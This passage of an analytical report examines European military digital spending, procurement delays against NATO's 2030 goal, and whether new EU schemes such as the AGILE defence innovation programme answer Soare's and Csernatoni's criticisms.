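| United States | 816.7 | 55.2 | 6.8% |

Soare calls the European pattern underinvestment. That fits the table's figures for Germany, Italy and Spain, but Britain spent a larger share of its budget on digital systems than the United States did, and France came close to the American share.

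Together the six European countries spent between $10.1 billion and $11.6 billion on digital systems, about a fifth of the American total. If they had spent 6.8 per cent of their combined $222.4 billion defence budget this way, as the Americans did, the total would have been about $15.1 billion. That would have closed only 8 to 11 per cent of the gap. Most of the gap exists because the American defence budget was nearly four times as large.

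The comparison is rough because European governments do not report digital spending as a separate budget line. The French, Italian and Spanish budgets separate investment from maintenance, but Soare could not always tell whether national totals included maintenance. The definition used greatly affects Britain's total. The £4.4 billion in the table matches the figure that Soare and her co-authors gave for 2021–22, but they also reported £24.9 billion for digital, cyber and IT over the decade from 2018, an average of £2.5 billion a year.

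Germany's figure also leaves out its €100 billion special defence fund, announced in 2022, which included a €21 billion plan for digitalisation. Spread evenly over ten years, the plan would add €2.1 billion a year to Soare's estimate of €1.0–1.3 billion. Digital spending would then make up 5 to 6 per cent of Germany's annual defence budget, even with a tenth of the whole fund added to that budget. The omission hardly affects the gap with the United States, but it makes Germany look much less willing to spend than it was.

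Sylvia chose not to compare digital spending in 2025, partly because countries record it under different headings and partly because spending more does not necessarily remove the obstacles to using the technology. Britain supports his second reason, since it was the biggest European spender in Soare's table but also had Windows 98.

### Whether NATO can meet its 2030 goal

NATO wants its digital transformation to allow forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace to operate together by 2030. Soare thought this unfeasible without urgent changes to procurement, budgets and skills. NATO itself assessed that at least 10 per cent of its workforce had to be digitally literate by 2030, five times the level at the time.

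Her main evidence is how long European projects take. Developing a concept takes two to three years, and delivery takes another three to four, or longer. Procurement comes between these stages, and she says it "can double or triple the initial concept-development phase". That could mean that procurement alone takes two or three times as long as the concept phase, or that the two together do.

| Stage | If procurement alone is two to three times as long | If concept and procurement together are |
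|---|---|---|
| Concept | 2–3 years | 2–3 years |
| Procurement | 4–9 years | 2–6 years |
| Delivery | 3–4 years | 3–4 years |
| Total | 9–16 years | 7–13 years |
| Completion, if work began in 2023 | 2032–2039 | 2030–2036 |

Soare's own total is "at least a decade". Of projects that started when her report came out, only the quickest would have met the 2030 deadline, and only on the more generous reading. A project starting now would miss it on either reading. Projects that began before 2023 had a better chance. NATO describes 2030 as a first milestone, so missing it would not mean the whole effort had failed.

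The sum is based on each stage starting only after the previous one ends, as in the waterfall method. A ministry that let the stages overlap could move faster. In 2023 Britain promised to deliver digital systems within three years of identifying the need for them. If it kept that promise, it could start a project in 2027 and still finish by 2030.

Soare attributes the stage lengths to unnamed industry and government officials and does not say how many she interviewed. Officials may speak more frankly when they are not named, but readers cannot tell whether the figures describe typical projects or memorably bad ones. Companies that sell digital systems also have an interest in telling researchers that procurement is too slow. Her comparison with civilian industry, where she says digital transformation takes under two years on average, is even weaker. Its source is a newspaper article about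 small businesses, whereas Britain's defence ministry alone was trying to integrate and replace more than 2,000 systems and applications for 200,000 users.

### Big changes or modest goals

Soare blames much of the delay on what she calls "incrementalism of choice". She argues that European governments are improving their systems gradually even though Russia's war against Ukraine has made the danger obvious, and she wants urgent and radical changes to procurement. By contrast, Sylvia thinks governments may do better to moderate their ambitions and concentrate on measurable, achievable objectives.

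Soare and Sylvia disagree less than it seems. Agile development is incremental, and Soare objects to increments that arrive a decade apart. Sylvia's advice mostly concerns how much a ministry demands of each system. A ministry could follow both by accepting this year a system that does 75 per cent of what it wants and improving it every month, provided its contract lets it change the code.

Even modest goals can leave units unable to share data if each project sets its own. Germany could make one battle group fully digital and meet every target, yet the next battle group might be unable to read its data. Sylvia himself describes interoperability within NATO as "a patchwork of integration platforms, APIs, and duct tape" (APIs are interfaces through which programs exchange data). A useful target for the German army would therefore cover at least two units. It might require a reconnaissance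 report from one to appear on the other's screens within a minute, without anyone using a mobile phone.

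## 2022 to 2026: whether new EU funding answers her criticism

In her work up to 2023, Soare complained that European Defence Fund (EDF) projects deliver too slowly, that the EU and NATO create new bodies before settling what they are for, and that no shared military plan connects the projects. The annual defence budgets of EU members grew from €262 billion in 2022 to €418 billion in 2025, according to the European Court of Auditors. The EU is also offering up to €150 billion in loans. Most of this money arrived after she wrote, so it is a fair test of her criticism.

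### The innovation bodies of 2021 and 2022

NATO created DIANA, the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic, in 2021. It supports start-ups and researchers whose technology has both civilian and military uses. The NATO Innovation Fund, a €1 billion venture capital fund backed by 24 allies, invests in start-ups developing such technology. In 2022 the European Defence Agency (EDA) launched the Hub for EU Defence Innovation (HEDI), which helps governments work together on new technology.

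Information about these bodies' funding is easier to find than information about what soldiers have received from them. The European Commission's *EU Defence Industry Transformation Roadmap* (2025) mentions all three but doesn't name a product that any of them has brought into use. ICDS credits DIANA with a central role in speeding up dual-use technology but also gives no example.

The hub gives some support to Soare's complaint about unsettled purposes. In the November 2025 roadmap, the Commission called it a platform for "close collaboration" on defence innovation, a vague phrase. Eight months later, EU negotiators were more specific in the rules for AGILE, a new programme for small defence companies. The rules, annexed to the Council of the EU's *Letter to the Chairs of the European Parliament's SEDE and ITRE Committees* (2026), describe a hub that organises innovation around military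 needs and connects promising products with testing, users and possible buyers. But a single line in a roadmap is weak evidence of what the hub's staff were doing before then.

NATO has since added a Rapid Adoption Action Plan, which aims to bring most new products into use within 24 months. NATO would have needed it less if DIANA and the fund had already solved the problem, although neither buys equipment for armies.

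### The Commission's case for small companies

In its roadmap, the Commission argues that Europe excels at complex weapons but that this is no longer enough. Ukrainian companies can deliver drones and software within weeks because they test them in battle and hear directly from soldiers. The Commission cites a finding that AI-enabled navigation raised the share of Ukrainian drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At those rates, ten hits would take 50 to 100 drones without the navigation and about 13 or 14 with it.

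Europe doesn't seem to lack companies willing to develop defence technology. Entrepreneurs have founded more than 230 start-ups in the field there since February 2022. Private investment in European defence and security start-ups passed €5 billion in 2024, five times the 2019 figure.

The Commission also concedes much of Soare's argument. It calls the path from an idea to a military capability "very slow and cumbersome" and admits a "notable disconnect" between defence research, including many EDF projects, and procurement. It wants governments to spend at least 10 per cent of their arms procurement budgets on emerging and disruptive technologies. It also promised a marketplace by the end of 2026 where governments could buy directly from companies with EDF backing, though the Commission can only encourage them to use it.

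### How the new schemes choose and pay companies

The EU Defence Innovation Scheme (EUDIS), which began in 2022, is the part of the EDF for newcomers to defence. It accounts for about a fifth of the fund's spending, or up to €1.5 billion by 2027. Companies must still form consortia to get its research and development grants, but a single company can join its business accelerator or use its matchmaking service to meet larger contractors.

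AGILE goes further by funding a single small or medium-sized company to finish a product. The Commission first agrees on "challenges" with the member states, each based on a specific military need. The EDA and the EU Military Staff help identify them, and needs that several states share take priority. Large arms companies may advise, provided this does not harm fair competition.

A company submits a proposal and a short summary, which the evaluators read first. Under the fastest procedure, the Commission can sign a contract based on the company's own declaration that it is eligible. It must then finish its checks within four months of the application deadline, and it pays nothing until they are complete. If the company turns out to be ineligible, the Commission ends the contract.

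AGILE normally pays a lump sum for agreed results, so the company doesn't have to account for every cost. The money can cover work that began up to three months before the call closed. Another procedure handles unsolicited ideas. The evaluators pick the best proposals, then decide whether the EU should give a grant, buy something or help in another way.

| | Ordinary EDF development grant | AGILE |
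|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Normally at least three organisations from three countries | One small or medium-sized company |
| Share of prototype costs | 20%, or normally up to 55% with bonuses | Up to 100% |
| Companies under foreign control | Eligible with guarantees that their government approves | Not eligible |
| Evidence of demand | At least two states intend to buy the product or use the technology | States help choose the challenges |

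Under AGILE, the small Estonian software company in the imaginary drone project could apply alone for, say, €3 million to finish software that navigates by comparing camera images with maps. The company would have to convince the evaluators that the software would be ready for use by the end of the project and that it was disruptive, which the rules define as bringing about a "radical transformation" in defence. Few products meet both conditions, but the rules also allow money for quick upgrades to existing products, which may help companies with more modest ideas.

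AGILE also makes the resulting products easier to buy. EU law normally requires defence ministries to hold a competition for large contracts, but it exempts cooperative research programmes, and the rules treat the purchase of an AGILE product as part of such a programme. Finland could therefore buy the Estonian company's software without holding a new competition.

AGILE drops the EDF's requirement for declarations of intent from at least two states. Those declarations were weak, but they made companies talk to potential buyers before building a prototype. AGILE relies instead on governments to choose useful challenges and on soldiers to try the products in field tests. This is probably a good trade for a small company, which could otherwise spend months collecting letters from ministries. However, AGILE can pay for a finished product before any government has said it wants that particular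 product.

### AGILE's legal status and size

The European Parliament approved AGILE on 6 October 2026 by 536 votes to 101, with 16 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs approve €115m defence fund to fast-track tech from lab to battlefield* (2026). The Council adopted the regulation six days later, according to the Council of the EU's *Programme for agile and rapid defence innovation* (2026), completing the legislative process. The regulation takes effect the day after it is published in the EU's Official Journal.

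AGILE runs only from 1 January to 31 December 2027, although projects can continue after that. The first call for proposals should open in early 2027, as Şeker reported for Turkey's Anadolu news agency in *AB, savunma inovasyonunu 115 milyon avroluk programla destekleyecek* (2026). The programme has therefore not yet paid for anything. Norway has decided to join, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to join EU's AGILE defence innovation programme* (2026), and Ukraine can take part without contributing money.

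AGILE will have €115 million for one year, nearly twice the €60 million that the EDF is spending on disruptive technologies in 2026 out of a total of €1 billion. AGILE's budget equals about 1.4 per cent of the EDF's 2021–27 budget using the commonly cited €8 billion or so, or 1.6 per cent using the €7.3 billion given in the AGILE rules. Both percentages understate AGILE's relative size because they compare one year of funding with seven.

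AGILE is still tiny compared with national budgets. EU members expect to spend about €454 billion on defence in 2026, nearly 4,000 times AGILE's €115 million. That money is also not all new. According to a European Parliament summary, the Commission proposed taking it from existing defence-industry and space programmes.

*Final green light for EU's 'AGILE' programme for rapid defence innovation* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that the Commission expects to support 20 to 30 projects. Each will receive €1 million to €5 million, according to Naftemporiki's *EU fast tracks defence innovation with 115 mln AGILE programme*. Good projects that AGILE cannot fund may receive a "Sovereignty Seal", a quality label that helps them seek other EU or national money. A government that pays for such a project can buy the product without a new competition.

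### Whether projects now deliver faster

Soare's complaint about speed is well supported for the older programmes, since no EDF project had finished by June 2025. *Precursor to €8 billion European Defence Fund suffered delays*, in Research Professional News, reports that the EU's auditors had already criticised delays and a lack of planning for the use of results in defence research since 2017. The fund was only four years old in 2025, and some of its projects are for large systems that would take a decade anywhere, but four years is much harder to excuse for software.

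It is hard to judge Permanent Structured Cooperation (PESCO) from its project counts. ICDS lists eight projects as completed, but that doesn't show how much equipment is in use. A project can end because the forces have what they wanted or, as with the Tiger helicopter upgrade, because its members have given up. An ongoing project may already have delivered something.

The EU can move faster when governments agree on what they need and have the money to buy it. In 2022 European factories could make only 300,000 to 400,000 artillery shells a year. In March 2023 governments set a target of one million shells for Ukraine within 12 months, and the EU paid for donations from existing stocks, supported joint purchases and subsidised extra production. Member states reached one million in November 2024, eight months late, with missiles included in the total. That is still quick by the standards of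 European defence cooperation. Unlike with most new technology, though, manufacturers already knew how to make the shells and which guns would fire them.

The Commission originally wanted AGILE's activities to produce results within 6 to 12 months. The final rules call for products that armed forces can use within one to three years. The two targets may refer to different stages, since a working demonstration could also count as a result, but the final target is less ambitious than the roadmap suggested.

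If the first call closed at the end of March 2027, the Commission would have until the end of July to finish its checks, and the products would be ready between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The Commission must report on the programme by 1 July 2028, including on how many of its products governments and companies have adopted, so it will have to judge AGILE before most of the projects can succeed or fail. It also hopes to apply lessons from AGILE to the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. By then it will know whether it can award grants in four months, but very little about whether armies want the products.

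### Whether the projects share a military plan

AGILE's challenges improve on the situation Soare described. They draw on the EU's agreed list of military shortfalls, and the programme must also take account of NATO standards. The larger European Defence Industry Programme, which has a €1.5 billion work programme, likewise has €325 million for joint projects in five areas: drones and counter-drone defences, maritime and seabed defence, air and missile defence, space, and the eastern border.

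However, a list of shortfalls doesn't show how forces would fight with the equipment. Several governments might agree that they need cheap drones to shoot down other drones, but they would still have to decide whether the interceptors should protect cities or troops at the front, who may fire them, and which radar will guide them. A company could meet all the requirements of the challenge and still produce an interceptor that doesn't work with the radar those forces use. The European Court of Auditors, which warned about bottom-up planning, also finds that EU and national funding are poorly coordinated.

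The EU may not need a military plan of its own, because 23 of its 27 members belong to NATO and already take part in NATO's defence planning. If NATO plans how Europe would fight, the EU could simply pay for the technology those plans require. This is a serious answer to Soare's complaint, but it leaves out the four EU members outside NATO and offers little help with operations that Europeans carry out without the United States.

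Projects for Ukraine have an advantage here. BraveTech EU, a partnership between the EDF and Ukraine's defence technology platform, starts from needs that Ukraine has identified, so its companies develop products for armed forces that know which enemy they face and can test the products at the front.

The Commission also wants a European Defence Data Space by 2028, a secure system for sharing data to develop military AI and predict maintenance needs. It could address the problem in Soare's example, where governments would not pool their repair records. So far the Commission has promised to discuss the idea with governments and industry, and governments still have the same reasons for secrecy.

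### Csernatoni's criticism

Csernatoni (2026), a fellow at the think tank Carnegie Europe, argues in *Europe Needs a Strategy for Its Turn to New Defense Tech* that the EU is funding a build-up of defence technology without a clear account of the wars it is preparing for or the military effects it wants. She considers the EU's main projects for drones, missile defence and the eastern border necessary, but does not think they amount to a strategy.

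This is close to Soare's view that AI needs an agreed military purpose. Csernatoni and Soare also agree that technology alone will not make Europe autonomous, and Csernatoni writes that autonomy depends partly on being able to decide under pressure. She puts more emphasis than Soare on foreign suppliers, citing estimates that the EU imports about 80 per cent of its digital infrastructure. She wants Europe to identify where it needs its own computing power and AI models and where trusted partners are the better option.

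Csernatoni acknowledges two objections to her argument. Several governments think member states and NATO should make decisions about military capabilities, and others ask whether the EU should carry out its existing strategies before writing another. The second objection has some force, because the EU already has a 2022 Strategic Compass, a 2025 white paper and several roadmaps. Another document would help only if it settled questions these left open.

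Some of those questions concern accountability, where Csernatoni goes beyond Soare. She worries that AI will leave people less time to think, lead them to trust its recommendations too readily and make it harder to tell who is responsible for a mistake. She wants the EU to decide, before its forces can fight at machine speed, which human judgements it will protect. She also warns against treating every start-up, laboratory and data system as a military asset. Soare worried that European politicians would restrict autonomous weapons without considering the military cost. The two concerns are compatible, because engineers could design a system more easily if they knew in advance which decisions a person had to make.

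The AGILE rules meet Csernatoni's concern only in part. They exclude lethal autonomous weapons that do not allow "meaningful human control" over strikes on people, but the negotiators added that checking this should not delay the programme. The exclusion also does little about people who trust a machine too readily. For example, software might suggest 200 targets an hour, leaving the officer who has to approve them 18 seconds for each. AGILE could probably still fund it, because a person makes the final decision.
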